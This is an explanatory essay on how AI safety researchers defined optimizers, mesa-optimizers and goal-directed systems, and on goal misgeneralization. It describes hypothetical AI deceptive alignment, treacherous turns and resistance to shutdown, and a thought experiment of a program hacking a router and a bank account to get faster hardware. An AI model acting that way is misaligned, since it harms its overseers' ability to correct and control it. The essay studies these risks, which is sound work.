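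Some readers thought Thornley was right only because of how he defined his terms. One objected that the theorems exist and are obviously about coherence, and that disputing their assumptions doesn't change that. Thornley answered that the argument based on the theorems fails whatever people call them, because its first premise is still false. The same critic found completeness quite reasonable, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacked complete preferences and wasn't obviously foolish. Thornley replied that he was working on it. A year later he published *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, which proposes training AI to have preferential gaps so that it won't resist being switched off.

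## 2019: a proposal to split the word optimizer

Gradient descent is an optimization process. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and three colleagues asked when the networks it produces would be optimizers too. They worried that programmers might train a network for one purpose and get a system that searches for ways to achieve something else. To say when this happens, they needed a definition of "optimizer" that some trained networks would meet and others wouldn't.

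Under their definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A delivery firm's route planner and gradient descent both qualify, but a network that only predicts journey times probably doesn't, however accurate it is.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible devices until one would hold the water in. Most networks that classify images aren't optimizers either, even though training optimizes them for low error.

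The example came from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who gave much of the credit to his colleague Abram Demski. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan argued against definitions that say a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Under such a definition, a bottle cap optimizes the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admitted that Yudkowsky's message-length test avoids this result, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap more simply than any account of its aims.

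He therefore added a second example, his own liver. Without it he couldn't earn money, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make his bank balance much higher. The liver's chemistry is complicated, so the definition can no longer exclude it on the grounds that a simpler description exists, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code without running it, because they hope to avoid running a dangerous optimizer. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed one.

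### Optimizers produced by training

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process, which they call the base optimizer. Programmers specify the base objective, which the training process selects for, but not the mesa-objective, which the network's own search selects for.

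For example, suppose programmers train a network to reach doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. A network that searches for routes to doors will get the same score as one that searches for routes to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red boxes, the first network will go to a door and the second will go to a box just as skilfully. The paper calls the second network pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere.

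The paper also defines a system's behavioural objective as whatever the system appears from the outside to be optimizing. Arguably even a brick has one, but it is as uninformative as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, which is constructed the same way.

Filan questioned the decision to define optimizers by their internals when he interviewed Hubinger for the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that gradient descent selects networks mostly for their behaviour and that researchers can tell very little about how networks work inside, so it might be easier to predict that training will produce something that *behaves* like an optimizer. Hubinger agreed about how training works, but replied that researchers can't tell from behaviour in training whether a network seeks doors or red things. He said that which kind of network training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency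 to favour some networks over others that perform equally well. Those biases favour certain internal structures, such as simple ones, so he argued that predicting their effect requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

His example of a system without a clear mesa-objective was OpenAI Five, a set of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. They looked as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they mostly followed many rules of thumb, which training had selected because they led to wins. When asked whether a thermostat was another example, he called it an edge case, then said it was probably a good one.

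Filan also described a maze-solving program with a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the length of the path, and another called "my_maximizer", to which a careless programmer has assigned a function that *minimizes*. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger said its mesa-objective is the negative of path length, since that is what the search favours. So "explicitly represented" can't just mean that some part of the program has the right label. A trained network has no labels, and finding its objective requires a good understanding of how it works.

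In 2021 nobody had that understanding. When Hubinger was asked how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, he said he had no idea, though he guessed that most were not. In the 2019 paper, he and his four co-authors were ultimately worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that internal search would produce such objectives, but admitted in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

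### Skalse's two senses

Two months later Joar Skalse, one of the five co-authors, published *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse 2019), which separates running a search from pushing towards an objective. An optimizer_1 solves a computational optimization problem. His examples are gradient descent, a linear program solver and a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values for a list of variables that make a logical formula true. An optimizer_2 optimizes its environment. Humans are his main example, because they robustly take actions that push their surroundings in a certain direction. He wrote that his co-authors had known of the difference while working on their earlier paper, and that he wasn't sure who had noticed it first.

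His example of an optimizer_1 that isn't an optimizer_2 is a linear program solver connected to an environment. Suppose the solver has to maximize $3x + 2y$, where $x + y \le 4$, $x \le 3$, and neither number is negative. The allowed pairs form a region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), where $3x + 2y$ equals 0, 9, 11 and 8. A linear function on a region like this always has its maximum at a corner, so the solver returns (3, 1), where the value is 11.

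Suppose someone connects the solver to a cart, which drives $x$ metres forward and then makes $y$ quarter turns to the left. The cart drives 3 metres and turns left once, so after four rounds it has traced a square and returned to its starting point. If someone shoves it 2 metres to the side, it traces the same square 2 metres over. The solver solves its problem correctly every time, but the cart doesn't tend towards any particular place.

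Skalse allowed an exception if someone does the connecting "in a particularly creative way". For instance, the cart could run on a straight track with a mark at 10 metres and a sensor that reports its position $p$. At each step the solver finds the largest number $u$ that is at most 3 and at most $10 - p$, and the cart moves $u$ metres. Starting from 0, it moves 3, 3, 3 and 1 metres and stops at the mark. Starting from 12 metres, it gets $u = -2$ and backs up to the mark. If someone pushes it away, it returns. The cart, sensor and solver together are now an optimizer_2, although the solver still only solves linear programs.

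His opposite example is a simple reinforcement learner that stores its estimates in a table. Suppose it moves left or right in a corridor of three cells, starting in the left cell, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the right cell, which ends the run. The table has an entry for each action in the left and middle cells, and all four entries start at 0. After each move, the learner updates the entry for the action $a$ it took in cell $s$:

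$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r + 0.9 \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward it received and $s'$ is the cell it reached. In words, the entry moves halfway towards the reward plus 0.9 times the best entry for the new cell. (The right cell has no entries and counts as 0.)

At first the learner moves at random. The first time it steps from the middle cell to the right cell, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it steps from the left cell to the middle, it moves that entry halfway towards $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the entry becomes 0.225. If it keeps trying both actions for long enough, the entries approach these values:

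| Cell | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 1.00 |

If the learner then always takes the action with the larger entry, it goes right every time, including after someone puts it back at the start. It is an optimizer_2 within its corridor. According to Skalse, it isn't an optimizer_1, because it runs no internal optimization algorithm.

That is open to doubt, because the learner chooses between left and right by comparing their stored scores and taking the larger, which is a very small search. The doubt is greater while it is still learning, because Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. But the example works without the comparison. After training, someone could write down the higher-scoring action for each cell ("left cell: go right; middle cell: go right") and delete the table. A machine following this two-line rule would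 move exactly as the trained learner did without comparing anything. It would be less adaptable. If someone moved the reward to the left end, it would keep going right, whereas a learner that was still exploring and updating its table would eventually learn to go left. Within the original corridor, though, the machine is an optimizer_2 and clearly not an optimizer_1.

Skalse proposed using "consequentialist", "or perhaps 'goal-directed'", for an optimizer_2. He didn't think an optimizer_1 needed a special word once people knew the difference. His first choice conflicted with Arbital's earlier use of "consequentialist" for systems that choose by forecasting. The two-line rule makes no forecasts, so it is a consequentialist in Skalse's sense but at most a pseudoconsequentialist in Arbital's. "Goal-directed" would have caused less confusion, because people had used it for homing torpedoes since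 the 1940s.

### Bostrom's passage on tool AI

Skalse thought that some arguments about AI risk slide from one sense to the other, and his main example is a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" when he argued that dangerous AI agents were unnecessary. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Tool AI*, his example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Bostrom replied that trouble could arise while such software was running. His argument goes as follows:

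1. If the software's search methods are sophisticated enough, they may include ways of managing the search itself intelligently.
2. The machine may then "begin to seem less like a mere tool and more like an agent".
3. The software may start by making a plan for its search, which covers where to look first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how best to use the available computing power.
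4. It looks for a plan that meets an internal criterion, such as a high enough chance of finding what the user asked for in the time allowed.
5. While looking, it may stumble on an unorthodox idea.
6. For instance, it might generate a plan that begins with getting more computing power and eliminating anything that might interrupt it, such as human beings.

A program that makes school timetables could easily do what the first, third and fourth steps describe. It might estimate that placing the science lessons first, because laboratories are scarce, makes it more likely to finish within the hour, and then work in that order. This makes it a better optimizer_1. The sixth step describes the pursuit of convergent instrumental goals, which would make the software an optimizer_2. Skalse wrote that Bostrom doesn't explain the jump between the two. Skalse didn't say which sentence makes the jump,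 but it comes between the fifth step and the sixth, where the plans change from how to calculate to what to do to the world.

For the timetabling program to make this jump, its plans would have to include actions such as ordering computers, not just different orders for placing lessons. It would need some way to tell that more computers would help it finish in time. Something would also have to carry out the plan, and in Bostrom's last sentence the software only generates it. Bostrom may have taken the first two conditions for granted, because he was writing about superintelligent software, which might well have a detailed model of the world. But then the danger comes from that model and from what the software can do with its plans, not from sophisticated search alone.

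*Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a discussion post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, had already raised a similar point. It read Bostrom as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and asked whether the two are basically the same. The linear program suggests that they aren't, at least in the sense that matters for power. The solver's objective is $3x + 2y$, and a faster computer doesn't make that objective any more about the world.

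Skalse claimed only that the argument was inadequate as it stood, and said that someone might be able to repair it. One commenter thought people believe in the jump from solving abstract problems to acting on the world because of evolution, which continued as usual until humans suddenly reached the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for their ability to affect their environment, which is optimization in the second sense, so it is not an example of selection for solving abstract problems producing something that acts on the world.

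### Is every optimizer_1 also an optimizer_2?

The most radical objection in the comments was that Skalse's two kinds of optimizer are the same kind. The commenter argued that a SAT solver is a physical object whose changes correspond to the steps of an algorithm, and that it acts on the matter around it, even though people think of it as working on variables and formulas. The commenter concluded that every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2 that deals with only a small part of the world because people have put up guardrails, and that the guardrails might fail.

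Skalse had answered a version of this in the post itself by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. If an optimizer_1 were just an optimizer_2 whose target lay inside the computer, both machines would be of the same kind. They clearly aren't, and the difference isn't that the second is more powerful, since the first might be better at solving linear programs.

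The objection is mistaken because affecting the environment isn't the same as optimizing it. A computer running a solver may warm its room by a degree, but unlike a thermostat, it does nothing to make up for the heat lost when someone opens a window. Another commenter replied with the general point that an optimizer_2 must systematically bring about a certain state of its environment, not merely change something outside the computer.

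But whether a system is an optimizer_2 under Skalse's definition depends on what counts as its environment, and one commenter asked what the environment of a SAT solver is. If a solver's environment is the part of the computer's memory where the answer goes, even the ordinary linear program solver pushes its environment towards a particular state, since (3, 1) ends up there whatever was there before. For arguments about power, the relevant environment includes power switches and people, and the ordinary solver doesn't push those towards any particular state.

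The objection therefore doesn't defeat the distinction. The commenter also worried, more modestly, that people would call something an optimizer_1 and stop thinking about what else it might do. Skalse agreed that this would be a mistake. He wrote that people should examine carefully whether the distinction is "leaky" in a given case, and that having two words makes this easier.

### Ways in which an optimizer_1 could act on the world

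Other commenters tried to give the explanation that Skalse thought was missing. One of them imagined a powerful optimizer that searches for the program that will answer a question soonest, then runs it. One possible program sends electricity through the computer so that it emits radio waves, which reach a nearby router. The program uses the router to break into a bank account, buys better hardware, and has it delivered and plugged in. It then finishes the calculation much faster than the original machine could have.

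Whether a search would select this program depends on how the search measures speed. Suppose the computer performs 100 steps an hour and an ordinary program needs 1,000 steps, so it takes 10 hours. The scheming program spends 200 steps, or 2 hours, getting hold of the hardware, then waits 3 hours for delivery. Its last 1,000 steps take 1 hour because the new machine is ten times as fast. A search that compares elapsed time would select the scheming program, which finishes in 6 hours. A search that compares steps would select the ordinary program, which uses 1,000 steps rather than 1,200. The commenter suggested much the same remedy, scoring programs with a fixed formula for speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms on paper.

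The search would also have to find the scheming program among a vast number of others and identify it as fast. If it tested programs by running them, the break-in would happen during the test. If it predicted their running times, it would have to account for routers, banks and couriers. Skalse replied that a superintelligent system can contain a search algorithm that isn't itself superintelligent and has no access to the system's model of the world. The commenter answered that the selected program could build its own model, using the computer's hardware as a kind of sense organ. This may be possible, but a search that has to predict running times would still need some basis for predicting that such a program would be fast.

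Still, the example fills the gap in Bostrom's argument for one kind of system, a very powerful search over programs that scores them by their real running time. It shows that the distinction can break down in such a system, and where an engineer could intervene to prevent that.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example in which nobody asks for speed. Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict hidden parts of a fixed set of data, such as missing words in a text. This makes the system an optimizer_1, and its task doesn't involve interacting with the world. But a very capable predictor might learn enough from the data to work out that it is an AI running on a computer. It might then hypothesize that its operations can affect its data by some accidental route, such as radio signals. Byrnes thought that if it used certain plausible rules of thumb to make predictions, it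 could end up choosing predictions for their effects on the world.

Each of these steps is uncertain, and Byrnes wrote that he wasn't very confident about any of it. The last step is particularly doubtful, because training on fixed data doesn't favour it. If the hidden word is "Paris", training rewards the system for predicting "Paris", and also trying to tamper with the file doesn't raise the score unless the tampering works. So the behaviour would have to be a by-product of habits the system acquired for other reasons. Byrnes's example makes it harder to be sure that a given predictor is only an optimizer_1, but it doesn't suggest that the two kinds are the same, and Byrnes called the distinction useful.

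Hubinger's comment matters more in practice because it doesn't require anything strange to happen. He agreed that an optimizer_1 generally won't modify itself into an optimizer_2, but a training procedure such as gradient descent can make the change from outside. He thought it very likely that in many cases training would produce an optimizer_1 early on and an optimizer_2 later.

The solver and the cart show how this could happen. Suppose that adjustable numbers determine how the sensor's readings enter the linear program and how the solution drives the motor. The numbers start out random, so the cart wanders. If a training procedure scores the cart by how close it gets to the mark, it will change the numbers until the cart goes there reliably. The procedure will have done the "particularly creative" connecting that Skalse thought unlikely to happen by accident. If it scored only the solver's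 answers to linear programs, it would not favor numbers that bring the cart to the mark. Whether training makes this connection therefore depends largely on what it rewards, and developers who train systems to act in an environment are rewarding this kind of change.

Hubinger's point is a serious one for anyone who hopes that a system will stay an optimizer_1, but it relies on the distinction, because the claim that training turns the first kind into the second assumes that there are two kinds. Skalse agreed with everything in the comment, and he told another reader that he hadn't argued either way about whether a supposed optimizer_1 could turn out to be an optimizer_2. He wanted people to notice when they moved from one sense of the word to the other.

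Hubinger also thought that the two kinds of optimizer pose different dangers. Pseudo-alignment needs only an optimizer_1, because every search has an objective and the objective can be wrong. A program that only prints routes through mazes could print routes to red things instead of doors. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later, probably needs an optimizer_2. To choose its behaviour based on what will happen after training, a system must take into account effects outside the current problem.

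In another reply, a commenter granted that not every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2, but thought that the most useful ones are. The commenter argued that people will want an AI that finds a cure for cancer which is also cheap, painless and free of side effects, and that such an AI needs a broad model of the world. With a broad enough model, it could work out that if people turn it off five minutes before it finds the cure, it will cure nobody. Skalse took this to be a claim about systems that produce plans for achieving something in the world. He found it quite plausible that such systems would behave like optimizer_2s, and saw no conflict with his post. The commenter's claim is a prediction about what people will build, much like Arbital's warning that an AI which doesn't plan may not be useful.

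### Other ways to draw the line

Hubinger preferred to call an optimizer_1 an "optimizer", and to use "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. Both words describe what happens inside a system, which fits his preference for mechanistic definitions, but he also thought Skalse's optimizer_2 was a useful concept.

The table applies the three definitions to some of the examples.

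| System | Optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues | Optimizer_2, for Skalse | Agent, for Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Doubtful, since it takes no actions | No |
| Linear program solver | Yes | No | No |
| Two-line rule in the corridor | No | Yes, within the corridor | No |
| Solver that tries to stay switched on | Yes | Yes | Only if it searches over ways to do so |
| Chess program that searches over its moves | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes |

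Hubinger and Skalse disagree about the two-line rule. One reader asked Hubinger whether his "agent" was a special case of an optimizer_1, in which case it didn't seem close to what people might want "consequentialist" to mean. By his definition it is a special case, so "agent" can't replace "optimizer_2". It leaves out every system that steers the world by rules or habits, which Hubinger guesses would include OpenAI Five. But those it does cover can find new ways to reach their objective, and these systems are the most likely to protect an off switch they have never seen.

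"Own action" also needs a narrow definition, because the linear program solver searches over its possible outputs, and if printing an output counts as an action, every solver is an agent. To exclude the solver, the definition has to require that the search tre
 its candidates as things the system could do, with effects that depend on which one it does.

Demski thought Skalse's distinction was much the same as his own distinction between selection and control in *Selection vs Control*. Shah proposed instead, in the September 2019 issue of his Alignment Newsletter, that the difference is whether the optimizer has knowledge about the environment. Typical SAT solvers have none. But if someone wrote a formula describing how the world works and asked an extremely powerful SAT solver for actions that would achieve some goal, he thought the solver would look like an optimizer_2.

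In the corridor example, the formula could state that a cart starts in the left cell, moves one cell at a time, and is in the right cell after two moves. The solver would return "right, right" and stop. The cart wouldn't move until someone connected it or pushed it. Byrnes asked Shah what he would call a solver that finds plans but doesn't carry them out. Shah said it felt more like an optimizer_1, and that a solver that acted in the world felt like both. In reply to Shah's suggestion, one commenter proposed that the difference might instead be whether the optimizer *cares* about the environment, but wasn't satisfied with that version or Shah's.

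Knowledge of the environment is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be an optimizer_2. The solver that prints "right, right" has all the knowledge it needs but moves nothing. The two-line rule contains no description of the corridor, and a commenter under Skalse's post noted that a system could stumble on an effective way of interacting with its environment without having a good model of it. But knowledge does affect how dangerous an optimizer_1 is once someone acts on its output. The answer (3, 1) has no bearing on the world until a person applies it to something, whereas a plan based on an accurate model of the world can be dangerous to carry out, like the oracle's plan for the bridge.

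## 2019 to 2021: other ways of dividing the ground

### Selection and control

Demski had divided optimizers into two kinds a couple of months before Skalse did. He wrote *Selection vs Control* in June 2019 in response to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. He started from Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which depends on how small a target a process hits among all the possibilities, and asked what kind of possibilities these are.

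What he called a selection process can try out candidates. His main example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs a candidate and evaluates it. Trying one candidate doesn't make the next one better or worse, and only the final output matters. The simplest selection process is a filter that keeps some things and rejects others. Natural selection is far more powerful than a single filter because it filters repeatedly.

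A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has sensors and can steer, but it flies only one of the paths it could take, and each turn affects both where it ends up and which turns it can make next.

This affects what the number of bits means. The program that finds the one clash-free timetable out of 1,024 exerts 10 bits, and anyone can check this by going through the timetables. The thermostats that keep ten rooms warm also exert 10 bits, but only if each unheated room would have had an even chance of being too cold. On a milder day that chance might be one in four. The probability that all ten rooms would stay warm without heating would then be $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.056, so the same thermostats, working just as well, would exert just over 4 bits. Demski concluded that measuring control is much more subjective than measuring selection. Someone has to decide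 what would have happened otherwise, and often has to infer the goal as well.

He arranged his examples roughly by how much they resemble agents:

- A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act.
- A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever its sensor shows that the temperature is off.
- A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. No part of it seems to represent a target, but it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings.
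- A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably works out its course from formulas and doesn't compare different courses.
- A chess program has to play a real game, where it can't take moves back, and it does so by searching through a great many possible moves before each one.

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but the definition also excludes plants and missiles, and he thought that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program. A powerful controller could push the world hard in a bad direction without searching for anything. But he thought such a system would be less likely to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is in a position to stop, because that takes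 explicit planning. He added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident about this.

The best way people know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in the chess program. This makes it easy to confuse how well the search does with how well the controller does. Suppose a delivery firm's planner finds the shortest route on its map, but the map includes a bridge that closed last week. The search worked perfectly, but the controller failed because the van can't cross the river. In a comment under Skalse's post, Demski complained that computer scientists make this mistake too. They test control methods in simulations, where they have access to the whole environment, and then make "improvements" that only help there. For example, a method that tries a thousand grips on the same vase can work for a simulated robot arm, but a real arm may get only one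 try.

Demski never found an exact definition of the difference between selection and control. He considered defining selection as a process that gets perfect feedback on its candidates, but gradient descent is selection and its feedback is often noisy. He also considered defining it as a process whose choices don't affect later ones. But that would include a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, who faces a control problem because he wins or loses real money on each play. Demski's best definition was that only the end result counts in selection, while every step counts in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this well, since the organisms it tries out are living in the real world all along. He concluded that he was probably still somewhat confused, and suggested that selection and control might be two ways to analyse a system instead of two kinds of system.

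### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint describes a program solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house as two examples of what he calls optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

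One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is the square root of 2, by repeating the update

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

where $4x(x^2-2)$ is the slope and $\eta$ the step size. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a first guess of 1, the estimate goes to 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393. Suppose someone now reaches into the computer's memory and changes it to 1.8. The next three estimates are 1.354, 1.399 and 1.411, and the program goes on to reach 1.41421 as if nothing had happened. If someone overwrites a variable in the middle of most other programs, they crash or give a wrong answer, unless they weren't using the variable.

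The target configuration here is the computer with the right number in that place in memory, and the basin of attraction contains the numbers from which the program gets there. Some first guesses fail, although Flint wrote that any number would work. From −1 the program goes to the negative root, from 0 it never moves because the slope there is zero, and from 100 it overshoots by more each time. This doesn't invalidate the definition, because Flint says that every basin has an edge. The builders' basin has one too: they will put back a wall that someone takes down at night, but no house will appear if someone scrambles the site so thoroughly that no builders are left.

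Many things aren't optimizing systems. If someone moves one billiard ball while the balls are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap isn't an optimizing system either, because a water molecule already outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

Skalse's definition of an optimizer_2 requires a boundary between the system and its environment, and readers had asked him where that was for a SAT solver. Flint avoids the question by treating the builders, the bricks and the site as one physical system and asking only how the whole develops. He thinks there is often no such boundary. A tree grows towards its full size, and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The DNA isn't the optimizing part, because each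 cell has its own copy, so changing a few copies makes little difference, and because DNA can't build anything without the rest of the cell.

Flint answers Filan's puzzle about the liver in the same way. A person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a part that system needs. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, since the whole system does the optimizing.

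This is a good answer to the puzzle, but people who worry about a dangerous AI want to know which part to change. Flint offers two measures that help. Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. When a robot is moving a vase, the two are easy to tell apart, because the robot can cope if someone shifts the vase, but a tiny change to the robot's code may stop it. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would send the vase to another corner, but no such change would make a ball in a valley roll anywhere but the bottom.

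Flint still counts the ball in the valley as an optimizing system, though it is like the marble in a bowl that Nagel added a condition to exclude. He accepts this because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over, so the system with the robot is more robust. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, describes a problem for any definition of this type, which is that people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive, and a rolling ball is neither. The research group Dovetail acknowledges on its wiki that terminology in this area is still unsettled.

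A review under Flint's essay was more critical. The reviewer pointed out that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing, since a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. Without them, the definition describes an attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems. (Flint himself had said the two were very close.) The reviewer's main objection was that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that people who ignore learning and talk only of the risks of optimization will have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, although neither calls for the same solutions as AI.

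The objection is right that "optimizing system" is too broad a term for what makes AI risky. Flint says that goal-directed agents are a smaller class within it, but not how to identify them. The breadth of the basin may help identify them. Since the surroundings are part of the system, a basin can include many valleys, with barriers in different places. A robot that gets the ball down in all of them must have some way of coping with whichever valley it is in.

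### Is "mesa-optimizer" too narrow?

In their paper, Hubinger and colleagues illustrate mesa-optimization mainly with an example from biology. Roughly speaking, evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, including plants, just follow heuristics that evolution has selected. Humans also search for ways to achieve their own goals, so they do things new to evolution, such as building computers, and things bad by its standard, such as deciding not to have children. In this example, evolution is the base optimizer and humans are the mesa-optimizers.

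Matthew Barnett thought that humans don't meet the paper's own definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective function. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), he predicted that nobody would find it easy to extract a coherent one from a human brain. He also doubted that people search much. They usually consider three or four options at most when making a decision, he argued, so the choice depends mostly on the rules of thumb that bring those options to mind.

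In the comments, Wei Dai replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett accepted that very deliberate planning might count, but said he was talking about typical human action, like walking around, looking for food or working at a job. Another commenter argued that untypical behavior can be what matters for safety, and imagined a prison with three inmates. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and socializes, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends one hour working on a way out. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, and they fail independently, all five will fail at once for Carol one time in 100,000. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make them all fail together, so the guards should treat him like Alice even though he spends most of his time like Carol.

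This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a system is safe because it searches only occasionally, but it doesn't answer Barnett's second complaint, that a system can go wrong in the same way without searching at all. He had designed a maze game in which a player picks up keys and uses each to open a chest, and scores only for opening chests. A small neural network might learn to play it by following the wall until a key is in sight and then going to the key. It compares no plans and just takes the move with the highest number in its final layer. An observer would still say it was after keys. If it learned to do this in mazes where keys were scarce, it would pursue keys just as competently in mazes where they were plentiful and useless.

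*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) implemented the game. A player was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With five keys and ten chests, a player can use every key it finds, but with ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are worth nothing and fetching them wastes time. The trained player collected as many keys as possible and sometimes visited chests. So the failure Barnett described does happen, although the player's behaviour alone can't show whether it followed a rule of thumb or searched for routes to keys.

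Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization" for cases where a system trained to do one thing does another once deployed, with results so bad that people would rather it had failed completely. "Goal misgeneralization" became the more common term. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it without the assumptions about internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues made. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses keys and chests as one of its tests.

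In a follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett described a program that lands a spacecraft. The landing pad is the ground between two flags, but in training the pad is always red, and the program ends up with a short list of rules, such as firing the thrusters to go left if red ground is to the left. When people use it somewhere with a blue pad and a red crater, it flies skilfully to the crater. Hubinger agreed that simple examples like this exist, but thought a system needs optimization to be capable enough, in enough situations, to pose a serious risk. He said he was still pretty uncertain about that.

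Hubinger replied that a system with such subroutines was an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, and he expected that researchers could read the rules without much trouble. He agreed that simple examples like the landing program exist, but thought that a system needs optimization to be capable enough, in enough situations, to pose a serious risk, though he said he was still pretty uncertain about that. His disagreement with Barnett matters to people who inspect networks, because they need to know what to look for. Someone looking for an objective in the landing program wouldn't find one written down, and would have to notice instead that a rule mentions "red" where it should mention flags.

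One of the 2019 paper's co-authors was sympathetic, and was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals, however one describes them, can differ from what training selected for. A commenter then set out three levels of worry. At the most general level, a system does something bad in new situations. At the middle level, it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, and the goal is wrong. At the most specific level, the system contains an explicit search, a model of the world and a utility function. The commenter wanted people to worry about the middle level, but thought most of the paper's readers worried about the most specific one. The co-author agreed, and admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level too, while acknowledging that this wasn't strictly correct.

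### Seven cases under four definitions

The table shows how the four accounts classify the same cases. Some entries apply an account's definition to a case that the original text doesn't discuss.

| Case | Optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues | Skalse | Demski | Optimizing system, for Flint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither kind | Neither kind | No |
| Thermostat | No | Optimizer_2 | Control | Yes, with the room |
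| Linear program solver | Yes | Optimizer_1 | Selection | Depends on the method |
| Chess program that searches | Yes | Both, within the game | Control, with selection inside | Yes, if it reliably wins |
| Table-based learner, once trained | Doubtful | Optimizer_2 | Control | Yes, with the corridor |
| Natural selection | The paper treats it as one | Probably optimizer_2 | Selection | Probably |
| Human | Disputed | Optimizer_2 | Control, with some selection inside | Yes, with the surroundings |

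The four accounts agree only about the bottle cap, and for different reasons: it doesn't search, it takes no actions, it has no sensors, and it can't bring back water that has leaked out.

The four disagree about the thermostat because Hubinger and colleagues look for search inside the system, and a thermostat does none, while the other three accept it because of its effect on the room's temperature. They split the same way over the table-based learner, though the entry for Hubinger and colleagues is "doubtful" rather than "no" because the learner makes a small comparison before each move, which might count as search.

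The linear program solver is a clear case for everyone except Flint. In the earlier example, the solver has to find the best of four corners: (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), worth 0, 9, 11 and 8. The simplex method moves from each corner to a better one next to it, so from (0, 0) it goes to (3, 0) and then (3, 1). If someone moves it to (0, 4) on the way, it still goes to (3, 1) next. According to MOSEK's *Linear Optimization*, a page from a commercial solver's manual, simplex can use a starting solution. Simplex therefore behaves like the square-root program, and the computer running it is an optimizing system.

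Another solver might check the four corners in order and remember the best so far. Suppose someone changes its record back to (0, 0) just after it has checked (3, 1). It then compares (0, 4), worth 8, with (0, 0), worth 0, and returns the wrong corner. This solver solves the same problem and is just as much an optimizer_1, but it doesn't recover from the disturbance. Some other methods are hard to test this way. MOSEK's interior-point method, for example, can't use a starting solution, so users can't start it from different points to see whether it reaches the same answer.

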